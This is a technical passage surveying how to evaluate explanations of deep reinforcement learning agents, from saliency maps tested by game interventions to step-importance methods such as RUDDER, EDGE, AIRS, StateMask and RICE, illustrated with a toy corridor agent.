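SARFA appears to perform very well or very poorly depending on whether the test uses a fill similar to the one that produced the map. With random fill, the results were even worse in Frostbite and Space Invaders. In the main comparison, no method beat the random map on the advantage measure. The random map led by only 0.02 in each game, too little to show that it was better, but the methods did not do detectably better than chance.

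Much of the trouble is probably that a frame full of noise, or one that is mostly black, is unlike anything the agent saw in training, so its response may be a poor guide to how it plays. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, found a clear example of this problem outside reinforcement learning, in a network that classifies breast MRI scans. They ran a deletion test, where lower scores are better, and filled the deleted patches with a value darker than anything in their test scans. The explanation methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358, about the same as deleting patches in random order, which scored 0.355. The researchers then removed the deleted patches from the computation by blocking the network's attention to them. The two best methods now scored 0.336 and random order scored 0.512, a large difference that did not appear in the first version of the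 test.

The ranking of methods comes from one network with 57% accuracy, so it may not carry over to other networks. Convolutional networks, the usual kind in Atari agents, have no attention to block. The developer of a game-playing agent can also change the game and let it draw a normal frame.

### Intervening in the game

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) first looked at how researchers had used saliency maps. They found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 of the 90 papers they reviewed. In all 46, the researchers took the highlighted regions to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also explained the behaviour. Only three claims came with an experiment to check the explanation. Greydanus and colleagues made eight of the claims, including their account of tunnelling in Breakout, and tested none of them.

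Some of the claims would be hard to test. One was that a Seaquest agent had noticed a diver but misunderstood it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues could not see how anyone could show that an agent had not "misunderstood" something.

Two of the three experiments changed the game, and both supported the original suspicion. The maps had suggested that a Pac-Man agent was memorising positions, so its developers placed an extra pellet beside a path it had followed in training. The agent ignored the pellet. A Space Invaders agent that preferred to shoot from the far left kept doing so after the developers inverted the formation of ships, and it failed to clear them. A map can therefore help a developer find a real fault if she tests what it suggests.

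Atrey and colleagues propose that researchers make each claim testable by naming the highlighted objects, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and the behaviour that results. They tested three such claims in Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games in which researchers can move objects and set variables directly. They trained their agents with A2C, an algorithm that learns a policy and a value function together, and computed gradient maps, blur maps and object maps. An object map is made by masking a whole object and measuring the change in the Q-values.

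The bricks around a tunnel in Breakout are often highlighted, which had led people to think that agents learn to aim at tunnels. If so, a tunnel should stay highlighted wherever it is. Atrey and colleagues shifted the wall of bricks sideways, and the highlighting weakened when the tunnel moved left and strengthened when it moved right. They also mirrored the bricks, with and without the ball and paddle, and the highlighting didn't follow the tunnel. The general claim that agents learn to aim at tunnels therefore failed, though the original map may still have been accurate for the original frame.

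Amidar is a maze game similar to Pac-Man. Saliency maps often highlighted the score display as strongly as the player's character, so the agent may have used the score to find its way around the board. Atrey and colleagues tested this by resetting the displayed score to 0 every few steps, changing it to random numbers, holding it constant, or making it count down from 3,000. All four changes affected the agent's reward, typically because it died earlier. The agent therefore did depend on the score display, as the maps suggested. But the highlighting stayed close to its original pattern under all four changes, and gave little sign of which would affect the reward most.

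For object maps, the correlation between the change in highlighting and the change in reward ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. The paper's main text describes three of the four correlations as statistically insignificant, but its appendix lists three of the four as significant. All four are weak regardless, since even 0.27 accounts for less than 8% of the variation. Reward is also an imprecise measure of whether a map explains actions, as the corridor's lamp shows.

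In Amidar, enemies seemed to be highlighted more when they were close to the player, which suggested that the agent had learned to spot nearby enemies and avoid them. But in object maps from 1,000 frames of ordinary play, distance had almost no effect on the highlighting. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies, the correlations between distance and highlighting were between −0.06 and 0.04.

In the appendix's blur maps, all five enemies were highlighted somewhat more when they were closer during ordinary play, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies, the relationship was statistically significant for only one of the five, at −0.13. A developer who only watched the agent play would have seen a real pattern but been wrong to conclude that distance caused it.

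Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent's behaviour but can't explain it on their own. Their evidence supports this, but it covers only three claims in two games, and they chose the claims by looking for striking or popular patterns. It therefore doesn't show how often claims based on saliency maps are false. They also warn that repeated interventions would not work well on agents with memory, because the agents might memorise the interventions.

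In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) responded to this criticism by pairing maps with tests of behaviour. They added up the scores for each object and compared many agents instead of interpreting single frames. In Breakout, the bricks' share of the highlighting rose from about 25% to about 60% when DQN agents had larger stores of past experience to learn from. Agents with smaller stores had similar normal scores but coped better when the researchers altered the bricks' appearance. The study used only three agents per setting, and the effect was weaker for a related algorithm. Still, developers should look for this kind of result, where agents with different maps also behave differently.

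The developer can run the same kind of test at the fork. Her map suggests that the agent turns left because of the mark, so she tries all four combinations of mark and arrow and finds that only the mark changes the probability of turning left. Two of these combinations never occurred in training, but unlike a blurred frame, they are corridors the agent could encounter.

### A console with known wiring

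Each of these tests compares a map with the network's behaviour, because nobody knows the network's inner mechanism well enough to check the map directly. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) set out to provide a complex system for which the correct explanation is known. They rebuilt the Atari 2600 console in software, once in the programming language Julia and once in JAX, a Python library for computing gradients. In tests on 64 games, both versions matched a reference emulator in every byte of the console's memory and every pixel on the screen. A researcher can therefore trace exactly how a joystick movement or a value in memory changes the picture.

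Gradient methods also need derivatives, and a console works in discrete steps that have none, or whose derivatives are zero. Maier and colleagues therefore pair each exact value with a smooth approximation:

$$\mathrm{STE} = \text{soft} + \mathrm{sg}(\text{hard} - \text{soft})$$

Here "hard" is the exact value, "soft" is the approximation, and sg means its contents are treated as a constant during differentiation. The two soft terms cancel when the program runs, so the result is exactly the hard value. The derivative comes only from the soft term and replaces the console's true derivative, which would be useless.

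They demonstrated the system on one scene from Space Invaders, where pushing the joystick right moves the player's cannon to the right. They computed how the screen depends on the joystick in two ways. An ordinary gradient was zero everywhere, because the cannon's position is a whole number and a tiny push doesn't change it. A reader could wrongly conclude from this that the joystick has no effect. When they smoothed the position, 100% of the gradient fell on the cannon. They also computed which joystick direction would move the cannon right, and got +35.7 for right, −35.7 for left and 0 for up and down.

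Developers can't use these scores to choose a saliency method, because Maier and colleagues didn't test the blur method, SARFA or any of the others. They say they have not ranked attribution methods or studied a trained agent. They also knew in advance where the smoothing was needed, so the perfect score confirms that their system works as designed but doesn't show that a method could discover an unknown mechanism.

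More fundamentally, the console is the agent's environment, so knowing how a joystick movement changes the picture doesn't show how the agent's network turns the picture into a joystick movement. To check a map of the policy, a developer needs to already know something about the policy itself. The corridor policy meets this condition because its probabilities were fixed in advance. With a real network, a developer can plant a cue during training and see whether the map highlights it. Maier and colleagues note that Greydanus and colleagues verified their maps in only one case, using an experiment of this kind.

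### Predicting the action from the map

Chen and colleagues proposed a test that needs neither a human judge nor a modified game. If a map captures why the agent acts, it should be possible to work out the action from the map. They do this with the action labels described earlier, giving priority to features near the agent. Their score, called agreement, is the share of states in which the prediction is right:

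$$L = \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\,\mathbb{1}\{\arg\max_a Q(s,a) = \hat f(s)\}\,\right]$$

where $\hat f(s)$ is the predicted action and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 for a correct prediction and 0 otherwise. On Atari games, perturbation maps predicted the agents' actions significantly better than gradient maps did, and better than an earlier approach based on attention.

Agreement is a single number that anyone can reproduce, but it measures the map together with the rule for which features count as near. Chen and colleagues wrote a separate rule for each game. In Pac-Man they used the number of steps to the feature, in Space Invaders the straight-line distance, and in Breakout the number of bricks in the way. A well-chosen rule could account for much of the agreement. One way to check would be to apply the same rule to random maps and see how much agreement remains.

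A more serious problem in the corridor is that both the correct map and the incorrect one, which credits the arrow, would achieve perfect agreement on the training forks. The arrow and the mark always agreed in training, so either map would predict the agent's most likely turn at every fork. Agreement can distinguish the maps only at forks where the arrow and the mark disagree, so the developer again has to intervene in the environment.

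### What a map that passes supports

The developer can say with some confidence that the mark influenced the left turn at this fork if the mark map changes when she scrambles the weights, the agent turns left again when she restores the mark, and adding or removing the mark in the corridor changes which way the agent goes.

She can state a general rule only if she has intervened widely enough. She has tried the mark with both arrows, so she has good evidence about forks like this one, but she doesn't know what the agent would do if the mark were a different colour or on the other side of the floor. In Breakout, moving the tunnel was enough to show that a pattern around one tunnel didn't hold for all tunnels, though people had assumed it would.

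The map is also weak evidence of anything like an intention. Atrey and colleagues considered two explanations for the highlighted score in Amidar. The agent might have learned that a rising score means more reward, or it might have memorised which action to take at each score. The map would highlight the score in either case. It also doesn't establish that an agent is "aiming" for something or "avoiding" it, so those claims need their own tests.

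A faithful map also does not show that a feature affected the agent's success. A map of the lamp would pass every relevant test here, although the lamp has no effect on the return. The developer has to score the time steps to learn that the episode's outcome depended on the turn at step 2.

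## Computing which time steps drove the return

The developer can score a step of the corridor in much the same way as she scored the floor mark. She replaces the agent's action at step t with a random one, leaves every other choice to the policy, and measures how far the expected return falls:

$$D_t = \eta(\pi) - \eta\big(\pi^{(t)}\big)$$

Here η is the expected return and $\pi^{(t)}$ is the policy with a uniformly random action at step t. At forks like those in training, the agent takes the correct branch with probability 0.9, while a random turn is correct half the time. The fork therefore scores 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. A random gait does not affect the expected return, so steps 1 and 3 score 0, however strongly the lamp influences the actions at those steps.

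In long episodes, randomising one step at a time takes a lot of computing. When Yu and colleagues ran this kind of search on 500 driving-simulator episodes of about 1,000 steps each, it took almost six days, while their own method, AIRS, took 13 minutes including training. They rule out using the search to explain an agent while it runs. But the search took only about 17 minutes per episode, so a developer investigating a single crash could wait for the result. Reliable scores might take longer, because one random replay is weak evidence of a step's effect on the return. When returns are 0 or 1, the developer may need 100 replays of a step to bring the standard error of its average return down to 0.05.

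To avoid the search, researchers have taken scores from the value function, fitted a model that predicts the return from recorded episodes, or trained a second network that randomises many actions in the same run. These three methods estimate different quantities, so their results can differ even when each works as designed.

### Which random action

Cheng and colleagues require the random action in StateMask to differ from the one the agent chose, so the replacement at the fork is always the opposite turn. The probability of taking the correct branch falls from 0.9 to 0.1, so the fork scores 0.8 instead of 0.4, although the agent and the corridor haven't changed.

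The two scores have a simple relationship. Suppose a step offers n actions, and let $\bar Q$ be the plain average of their Q-values. The expected loss is

$$V - \bar Q \;\;\text{(any random action)}, \qquad \frac{n}{n-1}\,(V - \bar Q) \;\;\text{(a different random action)}$$

Cheng and colleagues' rule doubles the score when there are two actions, raises it by 20% with the six actions in Pong, and raises it by less than 1% with the 165 in their version of StarCraft II. If every step has the same number of actions, the rule doesn't change how the steps rank. It can change the ranking in a card game, where the number of legal moves varies from turn to turn. For example, a loss of 0.30 on a turn with two legal moves would become 0.60, while a loss of 0.40 on a turn with ten would become only 0.44, so the first turn would now rank higher.

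She could also replace the action with the worst one available, which would give the fork a score of 0.9. A random action shows roughly how much return the agent would lose by acting carelessly at that step, while the worst action shows the most it could lose. Neither replacement is correct in general, so a step's score means little unless the developer knows which one produced it.

### Reading scores off the value function

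If the developer has exact Q-values, she can calculate $V - \bar Q$ without running the environment. Several older methods use closely related quantities.

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, wanted to pick moments for a short video that would show people how an agent behaves. They scored each state by the gap between its best and worst actions:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

In the same year, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, compared the best action with the average of all the actions, and called a state critical if the difference exceeded a threshold. Jacq, Ferret and colleagues (2022), in *Lazy-MDPs*, studied agents that can leave a choice to a default policy and pay a cost whenever they choose for themselves. Their "lazy gap" shows where choosing is worthwhile. Cheng and colleagues write it as

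$$\max_a Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_a\big[Q(s,a)\big]$$

The lazy gap depends on how the developer averages the Q-values. At a training fork, the correct turn has a Q-value of 1 and the other has 0. The gap is 0.5 if she weights the two turns equally, but only 0.1 if she weights them by the agent's own probabilities, because the agent already usually takes the correct turn.

| Score | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
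|---|---|---|---|
| V | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Best Q minus worst Q | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Best Q minus plain average | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Best Q minus average under the policy | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Loss from any random action | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Loss from a different random action | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

Every score except V identifies the fork. V is as high for the harmless gait at step 1 as for the turn, because the expected return stays at 0.9 until the agent turns. Cheng and colleagues used V alone as their baseline for both HIGHLIGHTS and critical states. The baseline's poor results in their experiments are therefore evidence against using V, but they provide little evidence about gaps between Q-values.

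They may have used V because it was easier to get. In the four games where they timed the methods, the agents came without Q-values, and approximating those values made the lazy gap much slower to compute than V or their own method. They also suggest that value networks tend to give similar outputs for consecutive states, which makes it hard to tell neighbouring steps apart.

A learned Q-network can identify the right step and still rank the actions there incorrectly. Like the policy, it could have learned to rely on the mark alone. At a fork where the mark and the arrow disagree, its gap would still be 1, but it would assign the higher value to the wrong turn.

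Even exact Q-values describe a state, not what happened in a particular episode. The gap between the Q-values at the fork is 1 whether or not the agent then turns correctly. To account for the action the agent took, the developer can use that action's advantage, Q − V, which is +0.1 for a correct turn and −0.9 for a wrong one. But the advantage still averages over everything that might happen later. Suppose a door on the correct branch occasionally jams. In an episode where it jams, the agent turns correctly but the return is 0. The turn's advantage is rightly positive, but it doesn't explain the failure.

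### Predicting the return step by step

A developer with nothing but recordings can train a model to predict each episode's return, then look at which steps the prediction depends on. RUDDER, by Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2019), does this with a recurrent network, which reads the episode in order and keeps a running memory. They designed it to speed up training when rewards arrive late, but its output also works as an explanation. After each step, the network g predicts the return from everything so far, and the step's contribution is the change in that prediction:

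$$c_t = g(x_1, \dots, x_t) - g(x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}), \qquad x_t = (o_t, a_t)$$

In the corridor, a perfect predictor estimates the return at 0.9 at the start and after the first gait. After the turn at the fork, its estimate moves to 1 or 0 and doesn't change again. The fork therefore contributes +0.1 in a successful episode and −0.9 in a failed one, and the other steps contribute 0. The starting prediction and the contributions add up to the actual return, so they account for that episode.

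Changes in the predicted return show when the result became predictable, which may not be when the agent influenced it. If the door jams at step 3, the prediction drops to 0 at that step, even though the agent's gait made no difference. The developer would have to randomise the action there to find out that the agent was not at fault.

*Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (Liu, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) describes the Deep State Identifier, which needs even less data. It uses only video frames and returns, with no record of the actions. One network predicts the return, and another learns a mask that selects a few frames. The return should be predictable from the selected frames but not from the rest. VisionMask does something similar with regions of a single frame. Like RUDDER, the Deep State Identifier could treat a frame as critical when it merely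 displays the result.

### EDGE: one set of weights for all episodes

Guo and colleagues put the readable part of EDGE at the end, where a linear formula makes the final prediction. They rejected attention and similar methods, which weight the steps as they enter a prediction network, because the rest of the network may not use the steps in the way those weights suggest.

EDGE first feeds the state and action at each step into a recurrent network, which produces a summary $h_t$ of the episode up to that point. A small network converts the last of these into a summary e of the whole episode. EDGE then turns the summaries into one number per step, using a Gaussian process. This is a statistical model of an unknown function which assumes that similar inputs have similar outputs. A formula called a kernel defines the similarity:

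$$k(x, x') = \exp\!\left(-\tfrac12 (x-x')^{\top}\Theta\,(x-x')\right)$$

Guo and colleagues add two such processes together. One compares steps through their summaries $h_t$ and the other compares whole episodes through e, so the model can use both what happened at a step and what kind of episode it was in. If $F_t$ is the resulting number for step t, the predicted return is

$$\hat y = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\, F_t$$

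and the weights $w_t$ are the explanation. For a game that the agent either wins or loses, the model predicts the probability of each result and has a separate set of weights for each. In the supplement, Guo and colleagues add a penalty on the size of the weights, to push most of them towards zero and make the rest easier to interpret.

Fitting the model exactly would require comparing every recorded step with every other. For Pong, they trained on 21,500 episodes padded to 200 steps, which makes 4.3 million steps and a table with 4.3 million rows and columns. They therefore learn a small number of representative points, 100 for Pong and up to 600 for other games, and compare the steps with those. Training then maximises a lower bound on how probable the model makes the recorded returns:

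$$\mathbb{E}_{q(f)}\big[\log p(y \mid f)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big[q(u)\,\|\,p(u)\big]$$

The left-hand term favors accurate predictions. In the right-hand term, u is the function's values at the representative points, and the penalty keeps their fitted distribution q close to the distribution assumed before fitting.

Each weight applies to the same time step in every episode. This suits the corridor, where the fork is always at step 2. In Pong, the paddle might hit the ball at step 60 in one rally, while in another the ball is already flying away at that step, so an average weight for step 60 means much less. Guo and colleagues suggest using the kernel to find steps in a given episode that are similar to the globally important ones. They also built a version in which a small network computes new weights for each episode, but only for games with a fixed set of results, because the exact calculation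 is much harder when the return is continuous.

Later papers disagree about how EDGE works. Cheng and colleagues write in the main text of the StateMask paper that EDGE has to build a separate model for each new trajectory. This conflicts with Guo and colleagues' description and with Cheng and colleagues' own supplement, where they call EDGE a global method with negligible explanation time. A developer needs to fit EDGE only once per agent. In *Generating Explanations from Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Episodic Memory*, Blakeman and Mareschal (2022) object more accurately that EDGE needs a second model and a whole set of episodes before it can explain anything.

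### AIRS: new weights for each episode

To get scores for individual runs, Yu and colleagues start from a simple linear model that compresses each state to one number, multiplies it by a fixed weight and adds up the results. They then replace each part that seems too crude. A recurrent network H reads the states in order and produces $x_t$, so that each step's representation includes what came before. One network, g, turns $x_t$ into a feature, and another, θ, computes the weight for that feature:

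$$\hat r = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \theta(x_t)\, g(x_t) + b$$

Because θ depends on $x_t$, the same position can have a high weight in one episode and a low weight in the next.

Flexible weights could differ wildly between two nearly identical episodes, so Yu and colleagues add a stability term to the training loss. It compares the gradient of the whole prediction f with the gradient it would have if the weights were constants. By the product rule,

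$$\nabla f = \sum_t \theta(x_t)\,\nabla g(x_t) + \sum_t g(x_t)\,\nabla \theta(x_t)$$

so the difference is just the second sum. Keeping it small means that a slight change to the episode hardly changes the weights, at least where the features are not zero. The model trains on the squared prediction error plus this term, multiplied by one millionth in their experiments.

Finally, AIRS scores each time step by the absolute value of its weight, $|\theta(x_t)|$, but sets the score to 0 outside the stretch of steps where the state correlates most strongly with the return. It measures this correlation at each time step across all the recorded episodes. Yu and colleagues kept a continuous stretch half as long as the episode.

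Different weights can give the same predicted return. If θ doubles at some state and g halves there, their product and the predicted return stay the same, but the step's score doubles. The stability term discourages rescaling that differs between states, but its coefficient is so small that the effect may be weak. EDGE is somewhat less prone to this problem because its Gaussian process assumes, before seeing any data, that values have the same spread at every step.

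AIRS also takes only states as input, not actions, which causes a problem in the corridor. Neither the lamps nor the view of the fork shows which way the agent turned, so the model's best prediction is 0.9 every time, and no step stands out. The filter could also discard the fork, because the agent succeeds equally often at left and right forks and the view there doesn't correlate with the return. If a later view showed which branch the agent had taken, AIRS would probably give the weight to that later step. Yu and colleagues' applications mostly avoid this problem because the effect of each action is visible in the next state, which for the malware agent is the altered program. A developer should still look at the actions just before and just after a high-scoring state.

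### When a good prediction credits the wrong step

The recurrent networks in EDGE and AIRS create another difficulty. The summary at step 3 includes information from step 2, so a model that recorded the turn could predict the return from step 3 alone. It could put all its weight on the second gait and be as accurate as a model that put it all on the fork. EDGE's penalty on large weights would not favour either model.

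EDGE's episode summary e makes this worse. It affects every step of an episode equally, so its total effect on the prediction depends only on the sum of the weights. If e alone could predict the result, the individual weights could take almost any values with the right sum.

The last frames of a game are especially risky because they often show the result. In a lost rally of Pong, Guo and colleagues found that EDGE gave its highest scores to the final few steps, where the agent misses the ball. They interpret this to mean that the agent lost because it was out of position. If so, the mistake came earlier, when the paddle moved to the wrong place, and by the last frame no action could have saved the point.

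Before reading any weights, the developer should check that the model can predict failures by testing it on wins and losses separately. Guo and colleagues also trained an ordinary recurrent network to apply gradient methods to it. It classified 88.9% of the Pong test episodes correctly, but it was so biased towards wins that it couldn't recognise the losing episodes, so its gradients could not have explained why the agent lost.

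### StateMask: randomising as much as possible

Intervening on the agent's actions avoids these problems, because changing the action at a step that only reveals the result does not affect the return. But randomising one step at a time can miss steps that matter together. Suppose a second fork lets an agent on the wrong branch cross back, which it does with probability 0.9. The agent now succeeds 99% of the time. Randomising either turn alone lowers this to 95%, but randomising both lowers it to 75%.

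StateMask covers such combinations by training a second network, the mask network, to randomise many steps in the same run. At each step, the mask network looks at the current state and chooses 0 or 1:

$$\text{action taken} = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{if } m_t = 0 \\ a_{\text{random}} \neq a_t & \text{if } m_t = 1 \end{cases}$$

where $a_t$ is the agent's own choice. The agent's policy π stays fixed. Cheng and colleagues train the mask network, whose weights are θ, to keep the expected return unchanged:

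$$\min_\theta \; \big|\,\eta(\pi_\theta) - \eta(\pi)\,\big|$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the agent with the mask applied. After training, a step's score is the probability that the mask network keeps the agent's action.

Never masking anything would solve this problem perfectly but make every step look critical. Cheng and colleagues therefore require the average rate of masking to be at least some constant c. In the corridor, with c = 2/3, the network must mask both gaits and leave the fork alone, which is the right answer. With c = 1/2, it could always mask the first gait and mask the second in half of the episodes, which would give a harmless step a score of 0.5. With c = 0.9, it would have to mask the fork in at least 70% of episodes. A developer doesn't know in advance what share of the steps is harmless, so she can't know the right c.

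In practice, Cheng and colleagues replace the limit c with a small bonus for masking, weighted by w. They set w to 0 in five of their ten games, so nothing in the training objective encouraged masking in those games. How much the network masked may then have depended on where its training started and stopped. In the two games where they varied w, the fidelity scores changed little.

### Training the mask network

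It would be natural to raise the masked return whenever it is below the original and lower it whenever it is above. Cheng and colleagues expected this to overshoot back and forth without settling. Their solution is easiest to see with numbers. If the original return is 0.9 and the masked return is 0.6, any new value between 0.6 and 1.2 is at least as close to 0.9 as before. In general,

$$\eta_{\text{old}} \le \eta_{\text{new}} \le 2\eta(\pi) - \eta_{\text{old}} \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; |\eta_{\text{new}} - \eta(\pi)| \le |\eta_{\text{old}} - \eta(\pi)|$$

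so each update should raise the masked return without passing the upper limit. The full problem for one update is

$$\max_\theta L(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(\theta) \le 2\eta(\pi) - \eta_{\text{old}} - \delta, \quad \mathbb{E}[m] \ge c, \quad \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big] \le \delta$$

L(θ) estimates the new masked return from episodes that the old mask produced. The estimate is accurate only for small changes, so the last condition limits how far the new mask's probabilities can move from the old ones.

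The training loop goes as follows:

1. Run the agent without a mask for 500 episodes and average the returns, to estimate η(π).
2. Run it with the current mask. At each step, sample the agent's action and the mask's choice, and carry out either the agent's action or a different random one.
3. From the rewards, estimate how much masking helped or hurt in each state.
4. Update the mask network by proximal policy optimization. A multiplier λ, which starts at 0, controls the direction: below 1 the update raises the masked return, and above 1 it lowers it. Add the bonus for masking.
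5. Estimate the masked return again. Increase λ if the return has passed the upper limit and decrease it otherwise, but never below 0. Return to step 2.

Cheng and colleagues prove that if the masked return starts at or below the original return, the gap between the two can't grow from one update to the next. If it starts above the original, no value satisfies both inequalities. The working algorithm replaces some of the proof's strict conditions with approximations. In their ten games, the final masked return differed from the original by 0% to 15%, and by about 5% on average.

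In a StarCraft II game that the agent won with an early rush, StateMask gave high scores to the first few steps, when the agent was producing workers and constructing buildings, and low scores to the final attack. By then the opponent had no army left, and the agent's units would have destroyed the remaining buildings without any orders. In a lost game of Connect 4, StateMask identified the second-to-last move, after which every possible last move would have lost.

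However, a mask can preserve the average return while changing every episode. Suppose the arrow and the mark disagree at half of the forks. The agent succeeds with probability 0.9 when they agree and 0.1 when they don't, so its expected return is 0.5. If the mask network reverses every turn, those probabilities swap and the expected return is still 0.5. Masking every step therefore fully satisfies the objective, receives the largest possible bonus and gives the fork a score of 0. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem within a single episode, where a helpful step and a harmful one can cancel out. The developer can reduce the risk by training separate masks on conditions where the agent does well and where it does badly.

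### The simpler objective in RICE

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RICE*, use StateMask's scores to decide where an agent should resume training, and simplify how the mask network learns. (Their symbols for the original and the masked policy are the reverse of those in the StateMask paper.) They assume that a random action is never better on average than following the policy, in any state:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \text{random}}\big[A^{\pi}(s,a)\big] \le 0 \quad \text{for all } s$$

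where $A^\pi$ is the advantage. Under this assumption, masking can't raise the expected return, so the masked agent never does better than the original. Keeping the two returns close is then the same as making the masked return as high as possible. The upper limit and the multiplier λ are no longer necessary, and the mask network can learn by ordinary proximal policy optimization. To stop it from masking nothing, RICE pays a bonus α for every masked step:

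$$R'(s_t, a_t) = R(s_t, a_t) + \alpha\, m_t$$

At a training fork, a uniformly random turn lowers the expected return by 0.4. The network therefore does better to leave the fork unmasked if α is below 0.4 and to mask it if α is higher. It masks the gaits for any positive α, since randomizing them doesn't lower the return. A fully trained mask in effect shows only whether a random action would lower the return by more than the bonus. A score between 0 and 1 may reflect a close decision or unfinished training, so a score of 0.8 doesn't necessarily mean a step is twice as important as one scored 0.4.

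Cheng and colleagues defend the assumption in RICE by arguing that a trained policy performs much better than a random one. That is usually true of the policy as a whole, but the assumption covers every state, and a faulty policy can be worse than random in the states that make it fail. When the arrow and the mark disagree, the corridor agent succeeds with probability 0.1. A random turn raises this to 0.5, so the mask network earns both more reward and the bonus by randomising the turn. The fork would therefore look unimportant in the episodes where the agent fails, although it would look critical in those where the agent does well.

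The StateMask paper's supplement contains evidence of this problem. Cheng and colleagues tested a nearly identical design, which maximised the masked return plus a term for masking, on four agents that played below their best. In all four games, the masked return ended further from the original than it did with StateMask. In the board game Breakthrough, the difference was 29%, compared with 13% for StateMask. They attribute this to the mask randomising the moves that were losing the game. The RICE paper, by many of the same researchers, reports that the simpler version matches StateMask's fidelity and trains faster, so it may work well for agents that are already competent. A developer trying to explain a failure has more reason to use StateMask's objective.

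### Agents that keep their own list of key moments

Blakeman and Mareschal built an agent that needs no separate explainer. It has a value network and a small memory of individual states, and it stores mainly those states that the network is bad at valuing. When the agent meets a state close to one in its memory, it relies more on the stored value:

$$V = \beta\, V_{\text{memory}} + (1-\beta)\, V_{\text{network}}$$

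The weight β approaches 1 as the match becomes closer. The explanation is a list of the memories for which β exceeded 0.5 during one test episode, with the action the agent took at each. In simple grid mazes, the list was a short set of positions and directions that covered the essential turns.

The list is easy to read, but it records the time steps whose value was hard for the network to estimate, and the agent's actions at those steps may not have affected the return. A state's value can be hard to estimate even when every action there leads to the same result. As with built-in attention, a developer can't add this memory to a finished agent.

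### Access and cost

| Method | What the developer needs | What a step's score estimates |
|---|---|---|
| One-step search | A policy to query and an environment she can replay | Loss of return when this action alone is random |
| Gap between Q-values | Q, or a way to approximate it | How much the choice of action matters on average |
| RUDDER | Recorded observations, actions and rewards | Change in the predicted return at this step |
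| EDGE | Recorded states, actions and rewards | Weight of this position in predicting returns across episodes |
| AIRS | Recorded states and returns | Weight of this state in predicting one episode's return |
| StateMask | A policy to query and an environment to run it in | Whether the mask leaves this action alone to preserve the average return |
| RICE's mask | The same as StateMask | Whether a random action costs more than the bonus |

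The methods that learn from recordings need no further access to the agent, but they may need many recordings. Guo and colleagues trained EDGE on between 21,500 and 31,900 episodes per game. A simulator can easily produce that many, but a developer with 50 logs from a real robot would be unlikely to get useful weights.

StateMask needs no stored episodes, but it has to interact with the environment while it trains. Cheng and colleagues used 800 training steps for CartPole, 20 million for a game between two simulated humanoids and 80 million for StarCraft II. Once trained, the mask network scores a new episode about as quickly as a value network would. A developer can't safely take random actions in a real car or power grid, so she needs a simulator for these, and the scores will be only as accurate as the simulator's modeling of what happens after a bad action.

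## Testing a reward-based explanation

Suppose a developer scores the steps of one corridor episode with two methods, and one scores the fork highest while the other scores the second gait highest. Both sets of scores may come from models that predict the return perfectly, so she can't tell from the models' accuracy which is right. She has to change the agent's actions at those steps and see whether the return changes.

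To test a reward-based explanation, Guo and colleagues rerun the episode in the environment rather than editing the recording. If the agent had turned right instead of left, it would have seen different things afterwards, so an edited recording would describe an episode that could never have happened.

### The replay test

Their test has five steps:

1. Score every step of a recorded episode and take the K steps with the highest scores.
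2. Find the longest unbroken run among those K steps, and call its length l.
3. Restart the environment and repeat the recorded actions up to the start of the run.
4. Take random actions for l steps.
5. Let the policy finish the episode, and compare the new return with the recorded one.

If the policy has a memory, it also receives the observations from the randomised steps, so that its memory has no gap.

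Repeating the recorded actions recreates the episode only if everything else repeats too. A pedestrian who stepped into the road in the recording may not do so the second time, so the developer needs a simulator she can reset to an exact earlier state. If she has only a log of a real crash, she has to rebuild the scene in simulation first. Cheng and colleagues leave building missing simulators to future work.

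Guo and colleagues combine the length of the run and the change in return into one score:

$$\text{score} = \log\frac{l}{T} - \log\frac{|d|}{d_{\max}}$$

Here T is the length of the episode, d is the change in return, and $d_{\max}$ is the largest change possible in that game. Lower scores are better. If randomising 10 of 200 steps changes the return by 0.8 of the maximum, the score is log 0.05 − log 0.8, or about −2.77 with natural logarithms. If randomising 40 steps changes the return by 0.4 of the maximum, the score is about −0.69.

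The score measures the effect per randomised step. A single step that changes the return by only 0.08 gets the same −2.77 as the ten steps that decided most of the game. This favours methods whose top steps are scattered, since their longest run may be just one step, which leaves the other K − 1 steps untested. Guo and colleagues suggest testing several separate runs as an improvement.

The formula also gives no finite score when the return doesn't change, because the logarithm of 0 is infinite. In a game that ends in a win or a loss, many single replays will leave the return unchanged. The developer can average the change over repeated replays before taking the logarithm, but an explanation that picks steps with no effect on the return will still have no finite score.

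In the supplement to their StateMask paper, Cheng and colleagues define the score with the sign reversed, so higher is better and the two examples become 2.77 and 0.69. The supplement also uses the longest run within the top K steps, as Guo and colleagues do, but the main text describes choosing a run of a set length that contains as many critical steps as possible. A developer comparing fidelity figures between papers should check both the sign and how the researchers chose the run.

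### Comparing with random steps

Yu and colleagues use a measure that is easier to read. They randomise the steps that a method selects, randomise other steps chosen by chance, and divide one change in return by the other:

$$\mathrm{RRD} = \frac{|R_{\text{select}} - R_{\text{origin}}|}{|R_{\text{random}} - R_{\text{origin}}|}$$

They call this the relative reward difference. A value of 1 means that the method did no better than picking steps at random.

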